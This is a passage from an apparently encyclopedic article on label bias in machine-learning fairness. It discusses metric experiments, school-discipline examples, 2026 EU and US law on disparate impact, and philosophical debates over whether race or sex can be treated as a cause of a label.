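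Demographic parity can be measured across the whole university or within each department, but it provides no reason to prefer one over the other. On a causal graph, one path runs from sex through choice of department to admission, and there may also be a direct arrow from sex to admission. The university's total combines both, whereas comparing applicants to the same department removes the path through department choice. The right comparison depends on the question, and finer grouping is not always better. If teachers recorded the same behaviour as "defiance" for one group and "chatting" for another, comparing suspensions within each category would hide part of the unequal treatment.

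Hinnefeld and colleagues treat Berkeley as a case of sample bias, because sex affects who enters each department's pool of applicants. It could also be a case of label bias if someone used admission as a label for academic merit. A woman would be more likely than an equally able man to have applied to a selective department, and so less likely to get in. Sex would then affect the label through a path that does not pass through merit.

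### The 2018 experiment

Hinnefeld and colleagues also tested how six metrics respond when a dataset has a known bias. They started with 129,993 people in the United States, each with a score from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services. They treated these scores as the truth and used a cut-off of 0.5 to assign labels. The base rate of positive labels was 12.2% for Black people (1,296 of 10,653) and 54.1% for white people (64,536 of 119,340).

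In Experiment A, they removed this difference by keeping only the white people and assigning each a race at random, so the two groups' base rates differed only by chance. In Experiment B, they used the original data, with its real races and unequal base rates.

For each experiment, the team made four datasets: one with no added bias, one with sample bias, one with label bias and one with both. To add label bias, they used the cut-offs of 0.3 for white people and 0.7 for Black people. To add sample bias, they kept every Black person, 80% of the white people with scores of at least 0.5 and only 20% of the other white people. This raised the share of positive labels among white people from 54% to about 82% and did not change the share among Black people. In the datasets without sample bias, everyone had the same 50% chance of inclusion.

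They then trained a logistic regression model on part of each dataset and applied the six metrics to its predictions for the rest. Four were the disparate impact ratio, equal opportunity, equal mis-opportunity and the difference in mean predictions, which measures demographic parity. The fifth, the difference in residuals, compares the average of prediction minus label in the two groups. The sixth, normalized mutual information, measures how much a prediction reveals about a person's race. It is zero when the prediction reveals nothing, which is exactly when demographic parity holds. The disparate impact ratio, the difference in mean predictions and normalized mutual information therefore all test for demographic parity, on different scales.

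Of the six metrics, only the disparate impact ratio had an established threshold for unfairness, so the team checked whether each metric ranked the datasets correctly. With equal base rates, all six showed the least bias in the dataset with none added, and all but the difference in residuals showed the most in the dataset with both sample bias and label bias. Most responded about equally to the two kinds, but the difference in residuals responded more to label bias and equal mis-opportunity more to sample bias.

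The metrics performed much worse when base rates were unequal. All six showed significant bias in the dataset with no added bias, because they could not distinguish bias from a real difference between the groups. Most responded more to sample bias than to label bias, and adding label bias alone barely changed most of them. The team concluded that detecting label bias is "extremely challenging" when base rates differ. They recommended normalized mutual information for data that may have sample bias, and advised against using the disparate impact metric when base rates are unequal.

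The response may be weak partly because raising the cut-off for Black people can only remove positive labels they already have. Up to 54% of the group could lose a positive label in Experiment A, but at most 12% could in Experiment B. The groups were also 42 points apart before anyone added bias, so a further shift of a few points would be harder to notice.

The experiment has serious limits. A contract prevented Hinnefeld and colleagues from naming the agency or releasing the data, so nobody else can repeat the analysis. The scores used as the truth came from an earlier model, and the team concedes they may have had sample bias or label bias of their own. The team tested only one type of model and one strength of each bias. Both biases favoured white people, who already had the higher base rate, so the experiment did not test a bias that offsets a real difference, as in case 3.

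Cases 1 and 2 show on paper that metrics can't distinguish bias from a real difference, so that conclusion does not depend on this dataset. The finding that metrics respond weakly to label bias is less certain. Ceccon and colleagues changed only the training labels and tested their models on data without the added bias. In the Adult census data, the equal-opportunity gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21 when they flipped a fifth of women's positive labels, and to 0.55 when they flipped all of them. In two other datasets, Compas and Folktables, even flipping every positive label in the disadvantaged group made no statistically significant difference.

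So equal opportunity can respond strongly to label bias, at least when the test labels are better than the training labels. But an auditor can't tell from a single value how much of the gap is due to biased labels. In the same census data, the equal opportunity gap between married and unmarried people was already 0.36 before the team flipped any labels, and 45% of married people earned over $50,000, compared with 7% of unmarried people.

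### What outcome measures do better

Outcome measures have one large practical advantage in that they don't require agreement on a causal graph. Two auditors with the same records, groups and definition of a positive outcome will calculate the same demographic parity gap. If they measured label bias instead, they might disagree about which variables confound the comparison or how finely to divide misbehaviour. They would also need Y, which demographic parity does not use.

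Judging bias by outcomes also covers harms that don't come from wrong labels. Suresh and Guttag cite facial analysis software that performed much worse on dark-skinned women. They also cite ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labeled pictures, of which about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it was much worse at recognizing certain things, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from countries like Pakistan and India. Even if every label in such a collection were correct, the model would still fail some people more than others. Comparing error rates by group or country would reveal this, but a search for label bias would not.

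Even correct labels and accurate predictions can do harm. Suresh and Guttag illustrate historical bias with word embeddings, lists of numbers that models learn from large collections of text to represent the meanings of words. These embeddings associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men because the texts do. The association may describe the texts accurately, but software that uses it can reinforce the stereotype.

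Case 2 raises a similar issue for schools. If conduct differs because housing discrimination put one group in worse neighbourhoods, suspensions still remove more of that group's pupils from class. A district may reasonably want to know this and act on it, but measuring only label bias would not reveal it, because the district's records have no label bias.

Measuring gaps in outcomes is also a quick way to decide where to look for bias. Calculating suspension rates by race takes minutes, while finding out how pupils behaved may take years of research.

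### How the law stands in late 2026

The EU AI Act combines both approaches. Its *Article 10* covers the data that developers use to train and test "high-risk" systems. Developers must have suitable practices for labelling the data and for stating their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For a model trained on suspensions, they would have to say whether a suspension is meant to represent misbehaviour or only the suspension itself. Any search for label bias has to start with that question. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination, a duty based on likely effects. The article sets no fairness metric or threshold for either duty.

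The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions when they need it to find and correct bias. Both approaches depend on such data, because measuring either a gap or a causal effect of a protected attribute requires some record of that attribute. Technical standards on bias and data quality were still drafts in mid-2026, when Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gave September as the expected start of public consultation.

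Deman argues in a student thesis that the AI Act treats bias as a technical fault and leaves discrimination to existing EU law. That law bans direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. It also bans indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without good justification.

Under a similar idea in American law, disparate impact, a neutral policy can be illegal because of its effects, whatever the intent. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the idea dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co., and Congress later wrote it into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The legal test involves more than the disparate impact ratio, because an employer can defend a practice as job-related and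 necessary for the business.

The federal government has been abandoning this approach since an executive order of April 2025. That December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The U.S. Department of Education did the same in July 2026 and gave school discipline as a main reason. It said earlier administrations had found schools guilty when they had applied neutral policies even-handedly, "solely because data indicated the school disciplined more minority students". In effect, it accused those administrations of mistaking case 2 for case 1.

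Critics replied that discrimination is not always explicit. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) quotes Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, who said the old standard was meant to stop "unjust and unnecessary" barriers that exclude people by race. On this view, a neutral policy can be wrong even in case 2, if it causes a group avoidable harm.

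The new federal test is intent, which differs from both outcomes and causes. Labels can be biased even if nobody meant them to be. A school that deliberately punished one group more harshly could still have equal suspension rates, as in case 3, and an investigator who looked only at those rates would have no reason to suspect it.

Employment law is changing less than the government's position on it. On 9 June 2026, the Department of Justice issued an opinion that holding employers liable for unequal effects alone is unconstitutional, and that such effects may serve only as evidence of intentional discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the federal employment commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines. But HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026) points out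 that Title VII still contains a disparate impact provision. Workers can sue under it and under state and local laws, and the courts will decide how broadly it applies.

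## When is a link between group and label unwarranted?

Hinnefeld and colleagues' 2018 definition of label bias covers any causal link from group to label that ground truth does not warrant. Anyone who applies it must therefore decide what to take as the ground truth. For suspensions, this means deciding what a suspension ought to record. An American court makes a similar decision in a disparate impact case, when it judges whether an employer's reason for an unequal result is good enough.

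### Three paths from race to suspension

Suppose race affects suspension in three ways. First, administrators punish group 1 more harshly for the same conduct. Second, pupils in group 1 are more likely to come from poor families, and poverty leads to more misbehaviour. Third, they are more likely to attend a strict school.

In this invented example, 20% of the pupils in group 0 misbehave and 25% of those in group 1. Strict schools suspend 50% of misbehaving pupils and other schools 30%, but administrators everywhere add ten points for group 1. Half of group 0 and all of group 1 attend strict schools, which have no effect on conduct, and no school suspends well-behaved pupils. The recorded rates are then

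group 0: 20% × (½ × 50% + ½ × 30%) = 20% × 40% = 8%

group 1: 25% × (50% + 10%) = 25% × 60% = 15%.

To see what each path contributes, we can start from group 0 and change one path at a time to what group 1 experiences.

| Path | Group 0's suspension rate if only this path changes | Does the path bypass conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators respond to race | 20% × 50% = 10% | Yes |
| Poverty affects behaviour | 25% × 40% = 10% | No |
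| Pupils attend stricter schools | 20% × 50% = 10% | Yes |

Each path on its own adds two points. Together they add seven, not six, because harsher punishment has more effect when more pupils misbehave.

The administrators' response to race is label bias, since two pupils who did the same thing get different records because of their race. The effect of poverty on behaviour is not label bias, however unjust the poverty, because the record reflects what pupils did. But if a school tends to drop a suspension when a parent can take a day off work to contest it, poorer pupils will have worse records for the same conduct, and that part of poverty's effect is label bias.

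Readers are most likely to disagree about the path through attendance at a stricter school, even if they accept every number in the example. If that path counts as unwarranted, harsher treatment raises group 0's rate from 8% to 20% × 60% = 12%, so label bias accounts for four percentage points. Otherwise, it accounts for only two.

Two pupils who start the same kind of fight can end up with different records if one attends a stricter school. A model trained on data from the whole district may then rate the pupil at the strict school as more likely to misbehave. If accused of bias, that school's principal could still truthfully reply that every pupil there faces the same rules, and perhaps that parents wanted a strict school.

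Part of the disagreement is about what the label should record. If Y is conduct, such as hitting or swearing, a school's strictness distorts the record. But if Y is breaking a rule of one's own school, a longer rulebook creates real violations. Wearing a hat indoors, for example, may break a rule at one school but not at another, so the path from group to label runs through Y. A strict school may also punish the same violation more heavily, and that effect still bypasses Y.

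How the district will use the model also matters. Differences in strictness do little harm if the model only ranks pupils within one school, but much more if the district compares schools, because strict schools will look like badly behaved ones. So if the label is supposed to record conduct across a district, there is a good case for counting differences in strictness as label bias, even if every school treats its own pupils equally.

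### Declaring which paths are acceptable

Kilbertus and colleagues build this kind of judgement into their method. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute may acceptably influence it, and they describe two starting points. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute unless it passes through a resolving variable. An analyst with what they call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it passes through a variable marked as a proxy for the attribute, such as a name. If the analyst has marked school strictness as neither, the sceptic counts a path through it as discrimination and the benevolent analyst does not. The 2018 definition takes the sceptic's view and accepts only paths through the true label. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a thesis that includes the work of Kilbertus and colleagues, describes marking variables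 in this way as making "deliberate judgment calls".

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) borrow the legal term "business necessity" for the influences that an analyst accepts. They illustrate the need for it with two invented models of admissions at Berkeley, both with a 14-point gap between men's and women's admission rates. In the first, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while the other departments admit 10%. Sex has no direct effect on admission, but 59% of men and 45% of women are admitted. In the second, the university ignores the department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women.

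Causal analysis can separate the direct effect from the effect through departments, but it can't show whether the effect through departments is acceptable. An analyst has to declare whether it is, and can do so separately for each variable. *PopResume* (2026), which tests AI systems that screen job applicants, sorts the variables on the path from group to outcome into those an employer may use out of business necessity, such as qualifications, and those whose use amounts to redlining.

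Analysts then calculate a path-specific effect by changing the protected attribute along some paths and leaving it unchanged along the others. The table above isolates each path this way. *The Fairness Field Guide* explains that dividing effects into direct and indirect is not enough, because the indirect effect can mix explainable differences with discrimination. In the school example, the effects through poverty and through school strictness are both indirect, but someone may want to accept one and reject the other.

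People must agree on which causal paths exist before they can declare any of them acceptable. *Causal Humility* (2026) reports the causal graphs that three standard algorithms inferred from the Adult census data. One graph contained several directed paths from sex to salary, but no path from any protected attribute to salary was fully directed in all three.

A path that is acceptable in the labels can also become unacceptable in a model. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which reviewers score job applicants with degrees in mathematics or statistics. Applicants with either degree deserve a 5, but reviewers add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. A model that sees only the degree learns to give mathematicians 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6 and statisticians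 4.4. The model penalizes statisticians because most of them are women, even though using the degree looked reasonable.

### When there is no fact behind the label

In the cases so far, what someone did was a fact, even when nobody recorded it, but whether a pupil was insubordinate depends on an adult's judgement. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil to put away a phone, and the pupil answers "in a minute". One teacher might consider this a harmless delay and another might consider it defiance. A video could show what the pupil said and did, but not whether it was insubordinate.

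*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that are difficult to collect, such as detailed assessments of health needs, from targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour. Insubordination poses a further problem because, while an undetected burglary still happened, there may be no fact about whether saying "in a minute" was insubordinate.

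Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, analyse such problems with ideas from the social sciences. They call what one wants to measure a construct, and how one measures it an operationalization. Even measurements of a simple construct such as height can be biased. In a study they cite of dating websites, both sexes exaggerated their height, but men did so more often and by more. A ruler can expose that error, but no such instrument exists for insubordination. Insubordination also seems to be what Jacobs and Wallach call an essentially contested construct, one with several and sometimes conflicting meanings. They recommend stating which meaning one intends to measure.

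They then assess construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to. One test is whether it agrees with other measures of the same construct that are known to be valid. Another is whether it picks up something it shouldn't, such as race. For insubordination, a second teacher's opinion is an obvious comparison, but both teachers might share a prejudice. Jacobs and Wallach give a similar warning about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crime, and this agreement would hide the flaw they share.

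Consistency doesn't establish validity either. An adult who is equally harsh on one group every day is consistent, but their judgments are still biased against that group. Other measures are clearly unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher whose effectiveness score, calculated from pupils' test results, rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year.

Insubordination has to be defined by something other than the adult's judgment. If it meant whatever the adult judges to be insubordinate, Y and Ỹ would be identical, and label bias would be impossible even if a teacher punished only Black pupils for saying "in a minute".

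Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, suggest a better approach. They start with a model in which each item has one true label, and errors come from the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies and temporary circumstances such as tiredness. They then extend the model to subjective tasks, where the true label may differ between annotators. In schools, this would mean no longer assuming a single true label Y for insubordination. We could still ask whether the same adult would have judged the same words and actions differently if the pupil had been of another race. This version of the causal test holds the observable conduct and the adult fixed instead of Y.

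The test would reveal a double standard, but not a questionable standard that a teacher applies to everyone. Suppose a teacher punishes a certain way of speaking as insubordinate, whoever uses it, and students in one group use it more often. The teacher passes the test, but whether that group's extra punishments are warranted depends on whether speaking that way really is insubordinate.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people and technologies construct every ground truth, so none is a neutral measurement. That seems right for schools, where even "fighting" requires someone to distinguish a fight from rough play. But adults have much less leeway in labelling fights than in labelling insubordination, because witnesses and injuries limit what they can plausibly call a fight. The 2018 definition is therefore easier to apply to suspensions for fighting than for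 insubordination.

### Accurate labels in an unjust world

Even a completely accurate record of conduct can reflect injustice, for example when past housing discrimination has led to differences in behaviour. Such a record has no label bias under the 2018 definition.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian set out two assumptions people make about such differences in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They distinguish a construct space, which contains the qualities a decision should depend on, from an observed space, which contains the measurements. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the two spaces essentially match. "We're all equal" is the assumption that all groups look essentially the same in the construct space. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses simpler, exact versions, which for labels amount to Ỹ = Y and Y being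 independent of A. If the recorded rates of two groups differ, at least one of these must be false, and both may be.

Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal". Under this reading, the groups may really differ, but only because of things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school, and decisions should treat them as equal. In their example, a college could admit applicants for their current ability or for their potential at birth. A test might measure current ability correctly and still be a biased measure of potential at birth. Similarly, if Y is how a pupil would have behaved after growing up in equal circumstances, even an accurate record of misbehaviour has label bias.

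Several researchers favour something like this wider view. Ceccon and colleagues introduce label bias by saying that labels "reflect undesirable disparities in society", which covers more than errors in recording. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that fair AI needs a new definition of ground truth, because data from a biased world reproduce its patterns. Ideally, the data would come from an alternative world without the past biases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) endorses the criticism that developers treat the reality outside their models as ground truth and often define bias as a departure from it. Under that approach, an injustice in reality doesn't count as bias. Yet a pupil whom a school removes from class because of a prediction misses the same number of lessons whether or not the prediction is accurate.

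The main reply is that accuracy and justice are separate questions, with different evidence and different remedies. A district can correct unequal punishment by changing how schools punish, but it can't repair a neighbourhood by changing labels, and it could do harm by trying. Suppose that 25% of the group that suffered the injustice and 20% of another group misbehave, and the district uses a model to decide where to send counsellors. If it adjusts the labels to make the groups equal, the first group will get too little help. If it uses the same model to decide whom to exclude from class, accurate labels will add to the injustice. The labels are the same in both cases, so the objection is to how the district uses them.

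Jacobs and Wallach separate the two questions less sharply, because they count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. In their view, a record that makes injustice worse is less valid for that reason. But they also want people to debate values openly instead of hiding them in mathematics, and the narrower definition makes this easier. With it, people can tell whether someone is disputing the accuracy of a record or the fairness of the world it describes. However, a dataset without label bias in this narrower sense may still be a bad basis for a decision.

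### Two assumptions about a fair world

Researchers who want to correct labels without knowing the true label Y must make an assumption about it. Favier and colleagues compare two assumptions about their imagined fair world. In the first, Y is independent of A, so the same share of each group has a positive true label. In the second, Y is independent of A given the features X, so people with the same features have the same chance of a positive true label whatever their group. They call the second assumption "We're All Equal", but Friedler and colleagues use that name for a different assumption.

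For schools, the first assumption means that the same share of each group misbehaves. The second allows the shares to differ if the groups differ in their features. If X includes family income, for instance, the second assumption allows any gap in misbehavior that comes from income.

Favier and colleagues use two small invented datasets of men and women with different degrees to show that data can sometimes rule out one of these assumptions. The table gives the share of each group with a favourable recorded label.

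| | Bachelor's (men, women) | Master's (men, women) | Doctorate (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0%, 0% | 75%, 50% | 100%, 67% |
| Dataset B | 33%, 33% | 67%, 33% | 67%, 67% |

They assume, as before, that the chance of a flip depends only on the group and the true label. In dataset A, women's rate of positive labels is two-thirds of men's at every level. This fits the second assumption, because the same pattern would appear if all of men's labels were correct and a third of women's positive labels had been flipped to negative.

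Dataset A doesn't fit the first assumption, as long as labels are more often right than wrong. No man with a bachelor's degree has a positive label and every man with a doctorate has one, so none of the men's labels can have flipped. Men's true rate is therefore their recorded rate, 45 out of 63, or 71%. Among women with doctorates, 67% have a positive label, so at most a third of women's true positives can have flipped. Women's recorded rate is 10 out of 37, or 27%, so their true rate is at most 27% ÷ ⅔, or about 41%, and can't equal men's.

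The reverse holds in dataset B. Men and women could have equal true rates overall, at any value from a third to two-thirds, but not within each degree level. Men with master's degrees and men with doctorates have the same recorded rate, so their true rates must be the same too. If women had the same true rates as men with the same degree, the two groups of women would also have the same recorded rate, but theirs are 33% and 67%.

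These checks have limited practical use because they require exact knowledge of the probabilities and can fail if label flips depend on anything besides group and true label. Even when the data fit an assumption, they don't prove it, since another fair world might have produced the same records.

Favier and colleagues treat their two assumptions as the extremes of a more general one, in which Y is independent of A given some chosen subset of the features. In choosing whether to include school attended in that subset, an analyst decides whether to accept differences in conduct between schools as real. Some features need particular caution, such as last year's suspensions. If the subset includes them and schools gave them out unequally, the supposedly fair world will contain the same unequal treatment.

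## Can race or sex be treated as a cause of a label?

The causal definition always includes an arrow from A. The formula for D(y) contains do(A = 1), an intervention that sets a pupil's race without changing their conduct. Nobody can carry out that intervention, and some researchers doubt that it makes sense.

An invented case can test their arguments. A teacher sends the school office a report on a pupil, called a referral, and an administrator uses it to decide the punishment. Suppose administrators read two referrals that are identical except that one pupil is called Greg and the other Jamal. In both, the pupil shoved a classmate in the corridor and has two earlier referrals. Over many such pairs, administrators suspend Jamal more often. Nobody's race changed, but it seems natural to say that race made the difference.

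### No causation without manipulation

*Statistics and Causal Inference*, a 1986 paper by the statistician Paul Holland, defined an effect as a difference between two outcomes for the same person, one with a treatment and one without it. We only ever see one of the two, but both have to be possible. Holland concluded that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes, even if the experiment would be impractical or unethical. The legal scholar James Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, recounts that Holland and Donald Rubin coined the motto "no causation without manipulation" for this view.

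Holland compares three explanations of a woman's good exam result: her teacher coached her, she studied, or she is a woman. Coaching can be a cause because the teacher could have withheld it. Studying is a doubtful case because it was her own choice. Being a woman is an attribute, and in Holland's view a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. Saying that she did well because she is a woman can therefore mean only that women did better than men on the exam.

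If Holland is right that race and sex cannot be causes, the causal definition of label bias fails. "The school suspended him because he is Black" would mean only that schools suspend Black pupils more often, and differences in conduct alone can produce that gap.

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, rejects two steps in the argument that race cannot be a cause. The first is that every cause must have an effect of the kind Holland defines. Holland's test rules out achievement at primary school as a cause of which secondary school a pupil chooses, although good marks plainly affect which schools will admit a child. The second is that a person could not have been of another race. This rests on the claim that no experiment could vary race, but Marcellesi describes one that might, in which researchers alter the genes of embryos 30 days after conception and swap the embryos between mothers.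 The experiment would be abhorrent and is beyond present science, but neither obstacle disqualifies it under Holland's rule.

Even so, the experiment would answer the wrong question. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that a rejected job applicant is not asking what would have happened after a whole life as a member of another race. In that life, the applicant might never have applied, and Jamal might never have been in that corridor. The experiment would also change conduct, which D(y) holds fixed. For Weinberger, what matters is whether race can vary while the person's other properties stay as they are, not whether they would remain the same person.

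### Does the comparison remove part of race?

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks the whole model is wrong, for reasons that go beyond whether anyone can manipulate race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the objection for causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, which means that one can change any mechanism without changing the others.

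Their main example is religion. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what being Catholic is, not effects of it. If all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. It therefore makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism has when Mass attendance and belief in the resurrection are held fixed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same of sex in the Berkeley admissions case. A graph with an arrow from sex to choice of department treats the two as separate. In their view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status. An analyst who compares men and women only within the same department therefore removes part of what the study was meant to measure. Kohler-Hausmann gives a starker example, which Weinberger retells. In a test for sex discrimination, a man and a woman go to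 job interviews in identical dresses. The dress means something quite different to the interviewer when the man wears it.

They also argue that the wrong of sex discrimination depends on the social significance of sex. An admissions officer who turns away people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes have no social significance, so this is not the kind of wrong that people mean by sex discrimination. Sex is different because of the social patterns that the analyst holds fixed. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that "discrimination" both describes an act and condemns it, and that detecting it requires an account of what the category consists of and a moral theory of fair treatment.

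For the two referrals, the objection is that the name Jamal is part of the social meaning of being Black, so race and name are not separate variables and a graph with an arrow from one to the other is wrong. But administrators still suspend Jamal more often, whatever one calls the reason. Weinberger makes a similar reply using Kohler-Hausmann's own example, a society in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. Lending a commoner a cape and stick would be a good way to find out whether pedestrians treat the two groups differently, though it would not explain why Royals have privileges.

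### Changing what the administrator perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, accept that an effect needs a possible treatment, and propose a different one. Instead of a person's race, the treatment is the decision-maker's perception of it. Let P be the race that the administrator believes the pupil to be. The measure of label bias becomes

Pr(Ỹ = 1 | do(P = 1), do(Y = y)) − Pr(Ỹ = 1 | do(P = 0), do(Y = y)).

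An experimenter can set P by changing the name on the referral, so nothing about any pupil has to change.

This reading also determines which variables an analyst may hold fixed. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, suggests counting the treatment as applied when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The analyst can hold fixed anything settled before then, but later variables may result from the perception, and holding them fixed can hide part of the effect. This error is called post-treatment bias.

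Suppose administrators first rate how serious the shove was. They rate it serious in 50% of Jamal's referrals and 30% of Greg's. They then suspend 80% of pupils in serious cases and 20% in the rest, whatever the pupil's name.

Jamal: 50% × 80% + 50% × 20% = 50%

Greg: 30% × 80% + 70% × 20% = 38%

The name adds 12 points. An analyst who compared only cases with the same rating would find no difference, because the bias is in the ratings. School records often contain such ratings, and analysts may be tempted to use them to measure conduct.

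Some current work on label bias relies on perception too. Isley and colleagues define a model's bias as the average difference between its scores for a "male-presenting" and a "female-presenting" version of the same application. Because the files include letters and essays, they change pronouns, titles such as "Mr.", words such as "son" and "daughter", and mentions of fraternities and sororities, as well as names.

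Marcellesi raises several objections to the perception reading. It seems ad hoc, since nobody insists that employers respond to perceived work experience rather than to work experience itself. When many people make the decision, it is unclear whose perception counts. And if race causes nothing, something else, such as skin colour, must cause the perception, so the employer arguably discriminates by colour rather than by race.

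The question of whose perception counts is easy to answer for the two referrals, where one administrator reads each file. But Marcellesi is right that perceived race and race can come apart, and this affects measurement. Suppose administrators suspend 60% of misbehaving pupils they take to be in group 1 and 40% of those they take to be in group 0, but mistake the group of one pupil in ten. Among misbehaving pupils, the suspension rates by actual group are then

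group 1: 90% × 60% + 10% × 40% = 58%

group 0: 90% × 40% + 10% × 60% = 42%.

Perceived race has an effect of 20 points, but a dataset that records each pupil's actual race shows only 16.

### What does an administrator perceive?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that the perception reading has the same problem. Perceiving someone as Black involves more than noticing skin colour, because it brings expectations that shape how one sees everything else. They cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when they took the person pushing to be Black. On this view, the administrator does not perceive race separately from the shove, so Jamal's shove and Greg's are different events in the administrator's mind, even though the two referrals use the same words.

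This is a good reason not to hold the administrator's interpretation fixed, but it is a weaker objection to the experiment, which holds only the text fixed. If the name makes the shove look violent and the administrator suspends Jamal for that reason, the comparison correctly counts the suspension as an effect of the name.

The earlier referrals are a harder problem. If teachers refer pupils in Jamal's group more readily, Jamal has probably misbehaved less than Greg, although their files are identical. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss the same problem with arrest records. Making two people equal in one respect makes them unequal in another, so an analyst has to decide which respect matters. If prosecutors charged white arrestees more often than Black arrestees who had the same records, this would show discrimination only if people with the same records should be treated the same.

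The definition of label bias partly settles what must be equal when two groups are compared, because it requires their conduct to be the same, rather than their files. An experiment with identical files meets this requirement only to the extent that the files describe conduct equally well for both groups. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject such experiments, but they ask researchers to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires.

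### Bundles, signals and levels

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, agree that society constructs race, but they think this makes causal research easier. If race is a bundle of elements, a researcher can study one at a time. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among the elements. One kind of study exposes people to a racial cue, such as a name. Another uses differences within a racial group, and could compare Black pupils who speak different dialects.

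On this reading, comparing the two referrals measures the effect of one part of race, the name. This claim is modest and defensible, but it doesn't explain why the experimenter chose "Jamal". Weinberger discusses a 2004 study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés with stereotypically Black or white names. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American names, because the people they surveyed did not perceive them that way. The names had to signal race, which suggests that a name stands for race and is not a part of it.

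Treating race as a bundle also changes what counts as a direct effect. If neighbourhood is part of race, then a strict local school no longer lies on an indirect path from race to suspension. The disagreement about whether that path is warranted then becomes a disagreement about what race consists of.

Weinberger proposes treating the name as a signal of race. The experimenter sets the signal to what it would have been if the pupil had been of another race, without changing the pupil's race. Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Buyers pay more for an original than for a near-identical forgery. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure this effect, but an experimenter can label an original as a forgery and see what people offer. Authenticity matters because society values it, but it is more than the label. Weinberger thinks race can likewise be socially constructed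 and still be distinct from its signals.

This works when the experimenter can isolate the signals. If the referral also gave Jamal's address, a new name might not change what the administrator believes. Weinberger describes a restaging of a 2016 presidential debate in which actors swapped the sexes of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump but kept their words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton", in part because he smiled so much. This doesn't rule out bias against Clinton as a woman, because people read a man's smile differently. But if a fair comparison required the actor to smile less, it is hard to say what else he should have changed. Weinberger concedes that the causal question has no clear meaning when the list of required changes is open-ended. Administrators usually meet the pupils they punish, so many school decisions are more like the debate than the two referrals.

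In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) object that Weinberger must treat everything associated with race as a signal, which leaves race as little more than appearance and ancestry. Their alternative uses two causal models at different levels of detail. Suppose a bird pecks at anything red. In the detailed model, it pecks because the object is crimson, and in the simpler one, because the object is red. Changing red to blue always changes the shade too, but this is not a problem as long as colour and shade are not separate variables in the same model. Race can likewise be a summary of detailed features, including names. Changing the name Greg to Jamal then changes race in the simpler model because it changes one of those features.

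Describing race or sex as a cause of a label is useful only if different ways of changing it have similar effects. Similarly, saying that a bird responds to red is useful only if the bird responds alike to crimson and scarlet. On a résumé, replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, changes the applicant's likely race, as a new name can, but employers may respond differently to the two changes. Mossé and colleagues regard whether such changes have similar effects as largely a matter for experiment.

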